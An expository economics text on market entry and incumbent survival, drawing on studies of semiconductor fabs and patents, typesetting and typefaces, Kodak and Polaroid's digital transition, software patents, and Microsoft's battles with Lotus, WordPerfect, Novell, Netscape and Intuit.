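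After a dispute over who had invented the integrated circuit, Texas Instruments and Fairchild agreed in 1966 to share the rights and license everyone else for 2% to 4% of profits on the chips.

### A billion-dollar plant

Intel, which Noyce and Gordon Moore founded in 1968, raised about $2.5 million from investors at the start and was soon making its own memory chips. Later start-ups could not have built a modern plant for a similar sum. A leading fabrication plant, or fab, cost about $100 million in the early 1980s and over $1 billion by the mid-1990s (Hall and Ziedonis, 2001, *The patent paradox revisited*). In 2005 Intel announced a $3 billion fab in Arizona.

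The plants also became obsolete sooner. A fab built in the early 1980s was expected to last ten years, and one built in the mid-1990s little more than five. Spread evenly over those years, the price comes to about $10 million a year for the older plant and almost $200 million for the newer one. General inflation explains only a small part of the difference.

About 115 start-ups entered semiconductor manufacturing between 1977 and 1984 despite the high costs. But by the 1990s, a new company that wanted its own modern plant had to sell an enormous number of chips just to pay for the building and machines.

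### Entering without a factory

A "fabless" company avoids that cost by designing chips and paying another company to make them. Xilinx, a start-up founded in 1984, had the Japanese company Seiko make its first chips. Depending on another chipmaker was risky, though, because the manufacturer might need the capacity for its own products or decide to compete.

In 1987 Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make only chips that other companies had designed. The Taiwanese government and the Dutch electronics company Philips supplied most of its capital. Chipmakers had by then widely adopted one manufacturing method, known as MOS, which made it easier for one company to design a chip for another company's factory.

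Suppose a plant costs $1 billion, lasts five years, and can make ten times as many chips as a new company needs. A company that builds the plant for itself must cover $200 million a year and leave nine-tenths of the capacity idle. If a contractor builds it and finds ten such customers, each customer's share is $20 million a year. With a quarter added for the contractor's profit, the new company pays $25 million a year, and only for the chips it orders.

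The plant costs $1 billion in both cases, so chipmaking is just as capital-intensive as before, but an entrant needs to raise less capital. An industry can become more capital-intensive and still get cheaper to enter if start-ups can rent the plant. In Teece's terms, contractors turned a specialized asset that start-ups had to own into one they could hire. Start-ups that do so take on a different risk, because the contractor may serve its biggest customers first in a shortage.

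Several experts in the 1980s thought the American semiconductor industry had too many small companies. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called it "too fragmented" to meet Japanese competition and recommended consolidation. The writer Charles Ferguson had made a similar case earlier in the decade. Langlois and Steinmueller report that he had largely withdrawn his views by 1993, and that American chipmakers went on to recover their lead. The commission's warning was too vague to score as right or wrong, but the industry recovered without the recommended consolidation, while new design firms were making it more fragmented.

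### Why chipmakers collected patents

The cost of a plant also changed why semiconductor companies took out patents. In surveys of American companies in 1983 and 1994, research managers in the industry rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from an invention. They relied more on secrecy, good manufacturing and getting to market first. Yet between 1982 and 1992 the industry's patents per million dollars of research spending doubled, from about 0.3 to 0.6.

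To explain this, Hall and Ziedonis interviewed patent managers and executives at four manufacturers and three design firms in 1998. They also collected the patents and accounts, from 1979 to 1995, of 95 publicly traded American companies that worked mainly in semiconductors. The sample therefore excluded IBM, AT&T, Motorola and every foreign company.

The study was about patenting and did not compare the survival of firms with and without plants. Its nearest thing to a survival figure comes from a test of 34 firms that were publicly traded before 1984 and had data through to the period 1989 to 1993. Eight other established firms dropped out along the way, so 34 of 42, or 81%, remained. That is much higher than the survival rates in minicomputers or disk drives, but the comparison is unfair because these firms were already large enough to sell shares to the public, and the study left out any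 with less than three years of complete data.

Interviewees pointed to a change in the law. In 1982 Congress created a court for patent appeals, which proved more favorable to patent owners. In 1986 a court order forced Kodak out of instant photography for infringing Polaroid's patents, and Kodak eventually owed Polaroid almost $1 billion. Texas Instruments also began winning cases over its chip patents and raised the royalties it charged.

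Chip manufacturers had more to fear than most companies from an order like the one against Kodak. A single chip might use hundreds or even thousands of patentable techniques, and any of them could belong to someone else. If a court stopped production, the plant would still lose value at $200 million a year, or almost $4 million a week, before counting lost sales. The owner of one minor patent could therefore demand far more than the invention was worth, which economists call "hold-up". Manufacturers defended themselves by owning enough patents to threaten the other side in return, so that both would prefer to exchange licences. Some negotiators simply compared the number of patents each side held.

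To test this explanation on the larger sample, Hall and Ziedonis modelled the number of successful patent applications a firm would make in a year:

expected patents = exp(*a* × log research spending per employee + *b* × log plant and equipment per employee + *c* × log number of employees + year effect)

The model they fitted to the 34 long-lasting firms also allowed for Texas Instruments' unusually heavy patenting. In this model, doubling a firm's plant and equipment per employee multiplies its expected patents by 2 to the power *b*. The percentages below are calculated from their estimates.

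| Years | Change in patents with twice the plant and equipment per employee | Change with twice the research spending per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to 1983 | −2% | +37% |
| 1984 to 1988 | +9% | +44% |
| 1989 to 1993 | +49% | +3% |

The first two figures for plant and the last one for research are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. By the 1990s, how much a firm patented depended on how much plant it had to protect and hardly at all on how much research it did, as we would expect from hold-up. One manufacturer interviewed raised its patent applications from around 100 in 1993 to over 650 in 1996 on a fairly stable research budget, mostly by applying for patents on inventions it had previously not bothered to patent.

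Licence fees made entry with a factory even more expensive. One executive estimated that a new manufacturer would have to pay $100 million to $200 million for licences to basic techniques, a tenth to a fifth of the price of a fab, and would learn nothing useful from them. In 1952, a licence to the transistor and a place in a training course had cost $25,000.

### What design firms wanted from patents

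Design firms had no factories that a court order could shut down, and those interviewed made little use of patents for bargaining. Two very profitable design firms wanted strong patent rights over their main products to stop direct competitors from copying them. Patents also helped new firms raise money, because investors could count a firm's patents before it had any sales.

The larger sample supports the interviews. Design firms founded after 1982 obtained about five times as many patents as older design firms with similar size, research spending and equipment. (The article describes this as a comparison with the rest of the sample, but its model estimates design firms separately.) Among manufacturers, newer firms patented only slightly more than older ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

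This matches the prediction drawn from Teece that intellectual property matters most to a start-up that lacks the other assets it needs. It is less clear whether stronger patents brought the design firms into the industry. Few in the sample entered before 1986 and many did afterwards, when patents were stronger but contract manufacturing was also spreading. Hall and Ziedonis asked executives at manufacturers and design firms to imagine the United States without patents, and the executives typically worried that this would discourage people from starting design firms.

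## Typesetting and photography go digital

Chip design firms used patents to make up for the factories they lacked, but the photography companies Kodak and Polaroid went bankrupt despite excellent patents on digital imaging. When typesetting became digital, the established manufacturers often survived even though they had worse machines than the newcomers and very little legal protection, because they could supply the typefaces customers wanted.

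### Slower machines from the old manufacturers

Typesetting means arranging text for printing. From 1886, printers could do it with the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast lines of text from molten metal. Its maker, Mergenthaler Linotype, dominated the industry along with Intertype and Monotype. According to *The Other Disruption* (Gans, 2016), this "hot metal" method had no serious alternative for about 60 years. Three new kinds of machine then followed, each replacing the one before.

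| New machine | First sold in about | How it formed letters |
|---|---|---|
| Analog phototypesetter | 1949 | Flashed light through an image of each letter onto photographic paper or film |
| Digital phototypesetter | 1965 | Drew letters from stored data on a cathode-ray tube, like a television's |
| Laser imagesetter | 1976 | Drew letters with a laser |

Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the industry from 1886 to 1990 to find out why established firms sometimes survive such changes and sometimes don't. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014), in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms*, quote her finding that incumbents invested at least as much as entrants in each new technology but built inferior machines. Her comparison of spending is approximate because it is based on interviews with managers and engineers.

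*Tripsas (1997)*, Study Smart's student guide to Tripsas's article, reports that incumbents' machines were significantly slower than entrants' after all three changes. Yet entrants displaced the incumbents only once.

The incumbents' machines were slower because their engineers kept too much of the previous design. Intertype's Fotosetter of 1949 was essentially a hot-metal machine that photographed each letter instead of casting it, according to the trade magazine In-Plant Impressions. Five years later a newcomer's machine, the Photon 200B, drastically cut the time needed to set text. *Trends in Phototypesetting Provide New Problems*, from the Alexander Lawson Archive, describes how the other hot-metal companies had by then made the same kind of conversion as Intertype.

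Mergenthaler's first attempt at a phototypesetter failed. It then hired people who knew the new technology, put them to work with its own engineers and designed a different machine from scratch, a process that took ten years. Intertype had been first to market, but Gans reports that Mergenthaler remained a leading manufacturer for much longer.

A ten-year delay could easily have been fatal. Gans compares typesetting with the industry that makes machines for printing circuit patterns onto chips, which Rebecca Henderson studied in the 1980s. That industry went through four major design changes. On average, entrants took more than half the market in their first year, while an incumbent that was first with a new design gained only 7%. Canon was the only incumbent to keep its market share throughout, and it too was usually a few years late.

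### Why customers waited

Newspapers and publishers cared about typefaces because their readers recognized them. If an entrant's machine set text twice as fast but lacked a newspaper's headline typeface, the newspaper would have to either change its appearance or keep an old machine for the headlines. The entrant could draw a similar typeface, but its next customer would want a different one. *Keep Calm and Manage Disruption* (Gans, 2016) reports that Mergenthaler had developed more than 1,000 typefaces.

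Gans notes that Mergenthaler's only intellectual property in a typeface such as Helvetica was the trademark on the name, so a competitor could imitate the letters but could not sell them as Helvetica. Tripsas said in an interview in Convergence's *How Firms Adapt To Technology* that other firms found the large typeface libraries difficult to replicate, which gave the incumbents time to adapt.

Incumbents' two other complementary assets, in Teece's sense, lost their value sooner than their typefaces did. Factories for one generation of machines gave no lasting advantage in the next. A network of salesmen and repairmen helped for longer, but mattered less once ordinary offices began to buy typesetting machines. The typefaces remained useful because customers wanted the same letters whichever machine produced them. Tripsas later argued, in *Customer preference discontinuities* (2008), that changes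 in what customers wanted had triggered all three changes of technology. Customers' attachment to familiar typefaces evidently changed much less.

Typefaces don't fully explain Mergenthaler's success, since Intertype and Monotype had them too. Gans thinks Mergenthaler did better because it used the extra time to design a better machine. Typefaces also didn't keep new firms out. A trade column from the late 1960s, Alexander Lawson Archive's *Typographer's View of Phototypesetting*, describes many of the firms then investing in the "booming market" as at an early, entrepreneurial stage.

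### Typefaces without the machine

Until the 1980s, a customer who wanted Mergenthaler's typefaces usually had to buy its machine. Adobe, a start-up whose founders had left Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, changed that with its printer language, PostScript. Any printer or typesetting machine that supported PostScript could print the same page. Adobe licensed typefaces from Mergenthaler, so the established firm helped to supply the product that let customers use its typefaces without buying its machines.

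WhatTheyThink's *The Day the Typesetting Industry Died* describes how Apple, Adobe, Linotype and the software company Aldus released the parts of a complete publishing system in 1985. A designer could lay out a page on a Macintosh, check it on Apple's laser printer and take the disk to a shop with a Linotype imagesetter, which printed at four times the resolution. The system probably brought Linotype new customers at first.

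But it also let in new suppliers of type. Desktop programs for drawing typefaces appeared in 1986, and within two years anyone with the right software could make a typeface, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*. Devroye's chronology in *Type Design Information Page* shows how quickly the old industry broke up. Harris, which had taken over Intertype in the 1950s, left the business in 1984. Linotype was distributing Adobe's typefaces by 1987, the year its owner sold it to a German bank.

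Linotype's typeface business outlasted its typesetting machines. In 1997 the printing-press maker Heidelberger Druckmaschinen bought Linotype's successor company and spun off a separate firm to sell only digital typefaces, according to Fonts In Use. *Renowned names in typesetting merge* (Label & Narrow Web, 2006) reports that by October 2006 Monotype owned that firm and its 6,000 typefaces, including Helvetica. A study of typesetting machines would count Linotype as an exit, although part of the old company was still selling typefaces, which its customers had valued most.

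### Polaroid's and Kodak's early start

Polaroid made cameras that produced a finished print within minutes, and it earned its profits mainly from the film. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid's response to digital technology in detail, and Wu and colleagues quote their figures. Polaroid formed an electronic imaging group in 1981. In 1986 it opened a microelectronics laboratory that cost about $30 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. By 1989 digital imaging took up 42% of its research spending.

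Polaroid's managers believed in the "razor and blades" model, in which a company sells the razor cheaply and earns its profit on the blades. They wanted a digital camera that also made instant prints, so that they could keep selling film. According to Tripsas, Polaroid had digital cameras it could have sold very early, but management held them back until the cameras could produce a Polaroid print. Customers were happy to look at their pictures on a screen. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

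Kodak started even earlier. One of its engineers built the first digital camera in 1975, and by the early 1990s 40% to 50% of its patents concerned digital technology. But Kodak also tried to make digital products that needed film. With its Photo CD system, customers took pictures on ordinary film, and a shop scanned the negatives onto a compact disc. This kept Kodak's film factories busy and gave work to the shops that developed its film. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

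### Was it a mistake to protect film?

Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model to show why a well-run company might choose the less promising technology. Suppose a digital camera would earn its maker $100 million a year, and a hybrid that still needs film would earn $60 million. An electronics company would choose the digital camera. But a film company could also sell film and prints to people who bought the hybrid. If those sales earned another $70 million a year, the hybrid would bring in $130 million, and the film company would choose it instead.

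The figures depend on what competitors do. If another company's digital camera attracts most of the customers, the company loses both the hybrid's sales and the film's. Complementary assets can protect a company from a new technology but also lead it to develop the wrong version of that technology.

The cash-register maker NCR had a milder case of this in the 1950s. It bought a computer start-up in 1953 and wanted its large sales force to sell the computers. The start-up's machine used binary arithmetic, and a senior engineer recalled that "when you talked about a binary machine, you scared our salesmen." NCR had the engineers design a decimal version. The company stayed in computers, but only after a deep crisis.

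Tripsas thinks instead that managers at Polaroid and Kodak could not imagine making money in any way but the one they knew. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, because a manager who calculates that film is worth protecting behaves much like one who simply believes it. Polaroid's refusal to sell cameras it had developed fits Tripsas's account better, since the research money was already spent and competitors were about to sell similar cameras.

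Her account fits Kodak less well. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, used the company's internal documents to trace its decisions over the half-century before its bankruptcy and found limited evidence of inertia. Kodak sold many digital products, bought companies with promising technology, backed start-ups of its own and, from the 1980s, gave digital work to separate business units. It failed even though setting up a separate unit is the standard advice for an incumbent facing disruption in Christensen's sense.

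Even a perfect move into digital cameras might not have saved Kodak from becoming a much smaller and less profitable company. Film customers bought more each time a roll ran out, but someone who bought a digital camera might need nothing more for years. Camera prices were also falling fast.

### Where the camera makers came from

*Exploring Capabilities in Rapidly Evolving Product Markets* (Thompson, 2005) has the best count of entrants. It covers 81 firms that were selling digital cameras to consumers in 1996 or 1997, when the market was taking off. Sales grew from a few thousand cameras in 1996 to almost 28 million in 2002. The counts below are calculated from Thompson's percentages.

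| Earlier business | Entrants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Television and video | 27 | 33% |
| Photography | 25 | 31% |
| Software and information technology | 18 | 22% |
| Office products | 5 | 6% |
| Toys, other electronics and the rest | 6 | 7% |

Thompson did not count start-ups separately, but there can't have been many. Only 17 of the firms had assets of less than $20 million, and some of those were probably older companies. In personal computers, by contrast, almost three-quarters of the makers were start-ups.

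In 2003, 38 of the 81 firms (47%) were still selling digital cameras, though three of them only put their names on cameras that other companies made. That is a higher share than in personal computers, where the average exit rate would have left about 35% of entrants after six years. The 47% may be a little too high, because Thompson left out ten firms for lack of data. If all ten had left the market, the rate would be 42%. The original list came from websites about the history of digital cameras, which could also have missed obscure firms that failed quickly.

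Most of the 38 survivors had very small market shares. In 2002, seven of them had 88.7% of world sales, and the smallest 26 shared about 1%.

Firms from photography were the most likely to survive. In one of Thompson's models, their odds of survival were about nine times those of software and information-technology firms of similar size from the same country. If a software firm had a 25% chance of lasting until 2003, a photography firm would have had about a 75% chance, and a television or video firm about 49%. These figures are rough, since the groups are small and Thompson did not test the differences between them directly. Size alone had no measurable effect on survival, but larger photography firms sold more than smaller ones.

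This agrees with Klepper and Simons's finding that radio makers outlasted newcomers in television. It contradicts some economists' expectation that a technology as widely useful as digital electronics would favour young firms. Camera makers already had a reputation with photographers and a way of reaching them, and they could buy image sensors from other companies.

Thompson's photography group combines firms that earned their money mainly from cameras with firms that earned it from film. Canon and Nikon could sell a digital camera to someone who would otherwise have bought one of their older models, but Kodak's digital cameras reduced its sales of film. Kodak would count as a survivor by Thompson's measure because it was still selling digital cameras in 2003, though it went bankrupt nine years later.

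Earlier research seems to have helped firms stay in the market. The 21 entrants that had built digital cameras or prototypes before 1996 had about five times the odds of survival of otherwise similar firms, but they did not sell significantly more cameras. All 21 came from photography or video, so it is hard to separate the value of their research from that of their background.

A firm's earlier business also affected the cameras it designed. Benner and Tripsas (2012), in *The influence of prior industry affiliation on framing in nascent industries*, studied the features of digital cameras introduced between 1991 and 2006 by firms from photography, consumer electronics and computing. Firms from the same industry tended to add the same features at the same time, and copied one another more than they copied outsiders. The influence of a firm's earlier industry faded as the firm gained experience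 with a feature. Experience from another industry could therefore help a firm survive but also narrow its idea of what a camera should do.

### What the digital patents were worth

In December 2012, eleven months after filing for bankruptcy, Kodak agreed to sell its digital imaging patents for about $525 million. 284 Partners, a valuation firm hired by Kodak, had estimated their value at $2.2 billion to $2.6 billion, more than four times the sale price. The price may understate what the patents would have been worth to a healthy company, because the buyers knew that Kodak needed the money, and Kodak had already collected fees from many of the companies that used its inventions.

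Kodak's patents gave it a claim on part of its competitors' revenue, but customers could benefit from them without buying a Kodak camera. A newspaper that wanted Helvetica had to deal with Mergenthaler. The Helvetica trademark was a much weaker right than hundreds of patents, but customers kept asking for the typeface by name, and it came with a typeface library that took decades to build.

Fujifilm had neither advantage and still did better than Kodak. It began research on digital imaging in 1975 and also made X-ray film, magnetic tape and copying paper. It later used its expertise in chemistry to make other products, including materials for display screens. Gans credits its managers with having started, by 1978, to think of it as an "image and information" company rather than a film company. That may have helped, but Fujifilm already had other products to fall back on, and Polaroid could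 not have gained those just by describing itself differently.

Polaroid's patents had been strong enough to force Kodak out of instant photography, but they could not stop customers from choosing digital cameras instead.

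## Packaged software and Microsoft

A software company needs almost no plant, unlike Kodak, which had film factories to keep busy. Once a program is written, each extra copy costs little more than the disk that holds it. One directory of technology companies listed 19,306 that developed or sold software in the United States between 1990 and 2004. If the cost of plant kept few companies out, other barriers must have mattered more. Two likely barriers were patents, which became much easier to get for software in the 1990s, and Microsoft, whose operating systems ran most personal computers.

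### How software became patentable

Software companies at first relied mainly on copyright, which in the 1980s gave them fairly strong protection. American courts then narrowed it. In 1995 an appeals court ruled that Borland could copy the menu commands of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, because the commands were a method of operating the program. Over the same years, patent protection widened in three steps:

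- In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a computer-controlled process for curing rubber. Lawyers took this to cover software tied to manufacturing or another physical process.
- In 1994 an appeals court opened the way to patents on software more generally, and in 1996 the Patent Office issued guidelines that settled most of the remaining doubts.
- In 1998 an appeals court upheld a patent on a system for managing mutual funds. After that, companies could more clearly patent financial software and business methods, such as a way of billing customers.

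At Patent Office hearings in 1994, IBM, Apple, Intel and Microsoft generally supported software patents, while Adobe, Autodesk, Oracle and many small developers opposed them. Most early software patents belonged to hardware makers, which already had patent departments.

### Patents and entry

In *Entry and Patenting in the Software Industry*, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2010) tested whether software patents kept firms out of markets. They chose 27 software markets, such as tax preparation, fax software and databases, whose technology was distinctive enough to search for in patent documents. They searched patent texts and read the Patent Office's classification manual to find the relevant classes for each market, then counted every patent in force in those classes.

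The average market had 2,384 patents. The number ranged from 17 in tax preparation to more than 7,400 in software for measuring performance. An entrant's lawyers might have had to check thousands of patents, although it would not have needed a licence for every one, since most had nothing to do with its product.

Cockburn and MacGarvie found that a 10% increase in the number of patents in a market was associated with a 3% to 8% fall in the rate of entry. They compared each market with itself over time, allowing for its sales growth, its number of firms and the quality of its existing patents, measured by how often later patents cited them. Markets with few patents per established firm gained about 25 entrants in each two-year period, while those with many gained about eight, but this difference proves little because the markets also differed in other ways.

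If that relationship held for larger changes, a doubling of patents would reduce entry by 19% to 43%. In the average market, patents doubled about every three and a half years. But these estimates assume that the new patents were as good as the old ones, and many were probably weaker. When Cockburn and MacGarvie stopped holding quality constant, a 10% increase in patents was associated with a drop in entry of only about 2% before the legal changes and 3% after them.

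Incumbents might also have taken out more patents because they expected competition, which would confuse cause and effect. The three legal changes helped with this problem because they strengthened patents in different markets at different times. Patents also took almost three years to obtain, so most of those in force just after a change had been applied for before it. The link between patents and lower entry grew stronger in those years, by about three times as much for young, specialized firms as for entrants in general. When the researchers assigned the legal changes to markets at random, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was responsible.

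Patents seem to have slowed entry without stopping it. The average market grew from 74 firms in 1994 to 202 in 2004. A Microsoft grant helped fund the study's data, though the main finding is unfavorable to the patents Microsoft had supported.

Having its own patents seemed to improve a firm's chances of entering a market. About 8% of entrants had applied for a patent relevant to the market they entered, compared with about 1% of the firms that stayed out. After allowing for size, age and experience, firms that had applied for such a patent were two to three times as likely to enter as those that had not.

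Much of that advantage probably came from patent holders being better firms. A company with good engineers is more likely both to invent something worth patenting and to launch a product. Cockburn and MacGarvie tried to remove this effect by modelling patenting and market entry together, using a firm's record of patents outside software to help predict whether it would patent software. The advantage fell to about 45%. A firm's own patents also didn't help it more after the courts strengthened them, although they should have if the legal right itself was what helped it enter the market.

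Firms with experience in other software markets were less deterred by others' patents and gained less from their own. This fits Teece's argument that patents matter most to a start-up without complementary assets. Even so, only 30% of entrants held any patent by 2006, so most evidently entered without one.

### Patents, money and survival

The evidence on how start-ups fared after entering a market is weaker than the evidence on entry. In *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms*, Cockburn and MacGarvie (2009) found that software start-ups received their first venture capital later if they were in markets crowded with patents. They also found some evidence that start-ups without patents were less likely to go public in such markets.

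Mann and Sager (2005), in *Patents, Venture Capital, and Software Start-Ups*, followed 877 American software firms that received their first venture capital between 1997 and 1999. Only 24% had obtained a patent by the end of 2004, compared with 56% of a similar group of biotechnology firms. The software firms with patents had raised a median of $26 million, and the others $15 million. The firms with patents were also more likely to have been sold or floated on the stock market:

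| Status in January 2005 | With patents (214 firms) | Without patents (663 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 4% | 8% |
| Still private | 54% | 63% |
| Acquired | 30% | 26% |
| Public or merged | 13% | 3% |

The timing of the patents counts against the idea that they attracted funding, and may suggest that the funding paid for them instead. About 9% of the firms had a patent before their first funding, and those early patents had no significant relationship with how much the firms later raised or how long they lasted. Mann and Sager said they could not separate the value of a patent from that of the technology it covered.

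Their failure rates also look too low. Only about 7% of the firms had failed after five to eight years that included the internet crash, while more than half of ordinary American information businesses close within five years. The database relied on investors' voluntary reports, so some of the firms still listed as private had probably closed without anyone reporting it. The share of firms acquired is also uncertain, because the text gives 10% but the table implies about 27%.

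European companies had a harder time getting software patents. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such", though the European Patent Office grants patents on programs with a further technical effect, such as controlling an X-ray machine. *Patenting behavior prior to IPO and the survival of European software firms* (Useche, 2013) covers 578 software companies that went public in six countries between 1997 and 2005. By the end of 2011, buyers had acquired 239 of them (41%), and another 82 (14%) had gone bankrupt or closed.

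About a fifth of the companies had applied for a patent before joining the market. The correlations in this early version of the study imply that about 6% of them failed, compared with 16% of the rest. The difference is large but based on only about seven failures among the companies with applications. The published version, *Patenting Behaviour and the Survival of Newly Listed European Software Firms* (Useche, 2015), reports that software developers with more patents were less likely to fail or be acquired, while those with better patents were more attractive to acquirers.

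Better companies may also apply for more patents, and Useche's controls for size, age, sales and profits can't rule that out. *Patents and the Survival of Internet-related IPOs* raises the same doubt about American companies. In an early version of Useche's study, companies that were already profitable had about 42% less risk of failing, but venture capital backing made no measurable difference. The 578 companies studied were those with enough financial information, out of 991 flotations, and companies that collapsed quickly may have left fewer records.

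Survival may not have been the founders' goal. In *Cash-Out or Flameout! Opportunity Cost and Entrepreneurial Strategy*, Arora and Nandkumar (2011) studied start-ups in information security, which sell products such as antivirus programs and firewalls. They measured both failure and "cash-out", meaning a flotation or a sale on good terms. They argue that founders who could easily get well-paid jobs elsewhere give up more by spending years on a small business. These founders therefore try to cash out quickly, even if this makes early failure more likely, while founders with fewer alternatives keep modest companies going. A start-up that lasts ten years may therefore have benefited its founder less than one that a larger company bought after three.

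### Five companies that Microsoft attacked

During the 1990s, many people in the industry believed that Microsoft would crush any software company whose market it entered. Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge in the US government's antitrust case, came close to making this an official finding in November 1999, when he wrote that Microsoft "will use its prodigious market power and immense profits to harm any firm" that threatened one of its core products. He specified neither a date nor the amount of harm, so nobody can test the statement strictly, but five well-known contests give some idea of when the popular belief was right.

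| Company and product | What Microsoft did | What happened to the product | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotus, 1-2-3 spreadsheet | Sold Excel alone and in the Office bundle | Lost its lead by the mid-1990s | IBM bought it in 1995 |
| WordPerfect, word processor | Sold Word alone and in Office | Lost its lead by the mid-1990s | Novell bought it in 1994 |
| Novell, NetWare | Built networking into Windows NT | Lost its lead by the late 1990s | Independent until 2011 |
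| Netscape, Navigator browser | Gave a browser away and built it into Windows | Lost its lead in about 1998 | AOL bought it in 1999 |
| Intuit, Quicken | Sold Money, then tried to buy Intuit | Kept its lead | Still independent |

Microsoft was a newcomer to most of these markets, but it diversified into them from operating systems, where it was the incumbent. It already had money, programmers and a close relationship with computer makers. Its victories over Lotus and WordPerfect therefore resemble those of the radio makers that moved into television.

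Lotus and WordPerfect also bet on the wrong operating system. In the late 1980s IBM and Microsoft were developing OS/2 to replace the original PC's operating system. In 1987 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, called it "destined to be the most important operating system, and possibly program, of all time." Lotus and WordPerfect put much of their effort into versions for OS/2, but customers chose Windows, especially after Microsoft released a much better version in 1990. Excel had been available for Windows since 1987 and Word since 1989, while Lotus and WordPerfect did not release Windows versions of their main products until 1991. Microsoft then sold Word and Excel together in Office for much less than the two cost separately.

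Owning Windows gave Microsoft an advantage in selling Excel and Word, but it doesn't fully explain their success. In *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis pointed out that both programs had already become the leaders on Apple's Macintosh, where Microsoft did not control the operating system. They also found that Microsoft's programs gained sales after magazine reviewers began to rate them above the competition. They argued that Microsoft won in spreadsheets and word processors mainly because its products were better.

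Microsoft's first attack on a rival could fail, as it did against Novell's NetWare, which let office computers share files and printers. In the late 1980s Microsoft and the networking company 3Com brought out a competitor called LAN Manager, but NetWare kept its lead. Windows NT, which Microsoft released in 1993 and improved over the next few years, hurt NetWare much more because companies could use the same system to share files and run other business programs.

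In 1994 Novell agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in stock for WordPerfect, expecting to compete with Microsoft Office. Less than two years later it agreed to sell the business to Corel for under $200 million. Novell lost its leading position but stayed in business for more than fifteen years, and later sold a version of the Linux operating system.

Intuit is the clearest exception to the popular belief. Its personal finance program, Quicken, had about 70% of its market in 1994, three years after Microsoft launched a competitor, Money. That October, Microsoft agreed to buy Intuit for about $1.5 billion in stock and to transfer Money to Novell. The offer suggests that Microsoft doubted it could win by competing. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in April 1995, and Microsoft dropped the deal the following month. It kept selling Money until 2009.

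Quicken users had years of financial records in the program, which made switching a nuisance, and Intuit had a long lead in a field that was only a sideline for Microsoft. But Intuit stayed independent partly by accident. Its owners had been willing to sell, and Microsoft would have acquired the company if the government had not sued.

These five companies are famous because they fought Microsoft, so the fact that four of them lost their lead is not a base rate.

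### Netscape and the antitrust case

In a May 1995 memo, Gates warned Microsoft's executives that Netscape, then about a year old, had 70% of browser use. He feared that programmers would write software for the browser instead of for Windows, and that customers would then stop caring which operating system they had. Some investors also thought Microsoft was in danger, and that November Goldman Sachs took Microsoft's shares off a list of recommended purchases because of concern about the internet. A few weeks later Gates announced that Microsoft would put the internet at the centre of its products, and Netscape's share price fell sharply.

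Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on its browser, Internet Explorer, and gave it away. Netscape raised about $140 million when it went public in August 1995, and it charged many of its customers for its own browser, Navigator, until January 1998.

Distribution mattered as well as money. Netscape could still offer Navigator for download, but connections were slow, so most people used whatever browser came with their computer or internet service. Microsoft's contracts stopped computer makers from removing Internet Explorer. Microsoft also gave AOL, the largest internet service, a place on the Windows desktop, even though AOL competed with Microsoft's own service. In return, AOL promoted Internet Explorer and largely excluded Navigator. Navigator's share fell from above 80% in January 1996 to 55% in November 1997, by estimates that Microsoft itself used.

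The US government and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against the company and in June 2000 ordered it split in two. A year later an appeals court unanimously agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its monopoly in operating systems, chiefly through its restrictions on computer makers and its deals with internet services. But the court cancelled the break-up and rejected the claim that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers. It also found nothing illegal in developing a browser and giving it away.

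The case does not prove that Netscape would have won a fair contest. Jackson found too little evidence that Navigator would already have brought real competition to Windows if Microsoft had behaved lawfully. Internet Explorer had also improved greatly by versions 3 and 4, and many reviewers thought it had caught up with Navigator.

Anyone who forecast in 1995 that Navigator would lose its lead within five years was right, but Netscape's owners were not ruined. AOL agreed in November 1998 to buy the company for $4.2 billion in stock, a cash-out in Arora and Nandkumar's terms. Jackson's narrower statement fits the five cases better than the popular belief does. To stop Netscape, which threatened Windows, Microsoft was willing to help AOL, a competitor of its own internet service. It never made a comparable effort against Intuit, whose Quicken threatened no core product.

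### Running an old and a new business together

Microsoft beat Netscape but did not lead most of the businesses that grew up on the web. Similarly, IBM's personal computer succeeded, but makers of compatible machines then took most of the market. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012), by Timothy Bresnahan, Shane Greenstein and Rebecca Henderson, compares the two companies and asks why a rich incumbent that has recognized a new market can't simply set up a small company inside itself and behave like a start-up.

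At first, IBM let a separate group in Florida ignore many of its usual rules, and Microsoft gave its internet work to a new division with a good deal of freedom. Both groups moved quickly and sold successful products, so neither a failure to recognize the new technology nor slow decision-making explains what happened later.

Bresnahan and his co-authors trace the trouble to assets that the old and new businesses had to share. Economies of scope arise when one company can run two businesses more cheaply or effectively than two separate companies could, for example by sharing a brand or sales force. Diseconomies of scope arise when the two businesses need the same asset for conflicting purposes.

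The most important asset IBM's businesses shared was the company's reputation. Large customers expected IBM to support its products for years and make them work together, but the personal-computer group needed to bring out new models quickly, using other companies' parts and selling through independent shops. If one of its computers disappointed a bank, the bank might think less of IBM's mainframes too. As personal computers became important to those customers, senior managers took more control of the group, and it lost much of the freedom that had made it fast.

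Some managers in Microsoft's internet division wanted a browser that worked well on every kind of computer, because that would attract the most users and web developers. The Windows managers wanted to use the browser to make Windows more valuable. Both groups depended on the same deals with computer makers and relationships with programmers, so Microsoft could not fully follow both plans. Its senior managers sided with the Windows managers, whose product was earning most of the money, and the internet division lost its independence.

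On this account, an incumbent can make good decisions at every stage and still handicap its new business. Protecting Windows was probably worth more to Microsoft in the late 1990s than anything its internet division could have earned soon. This problem differs from cannibalization, which Igami measured in disk drives, because the old and new businesses can interfere with each other even if they never compete for a sale.

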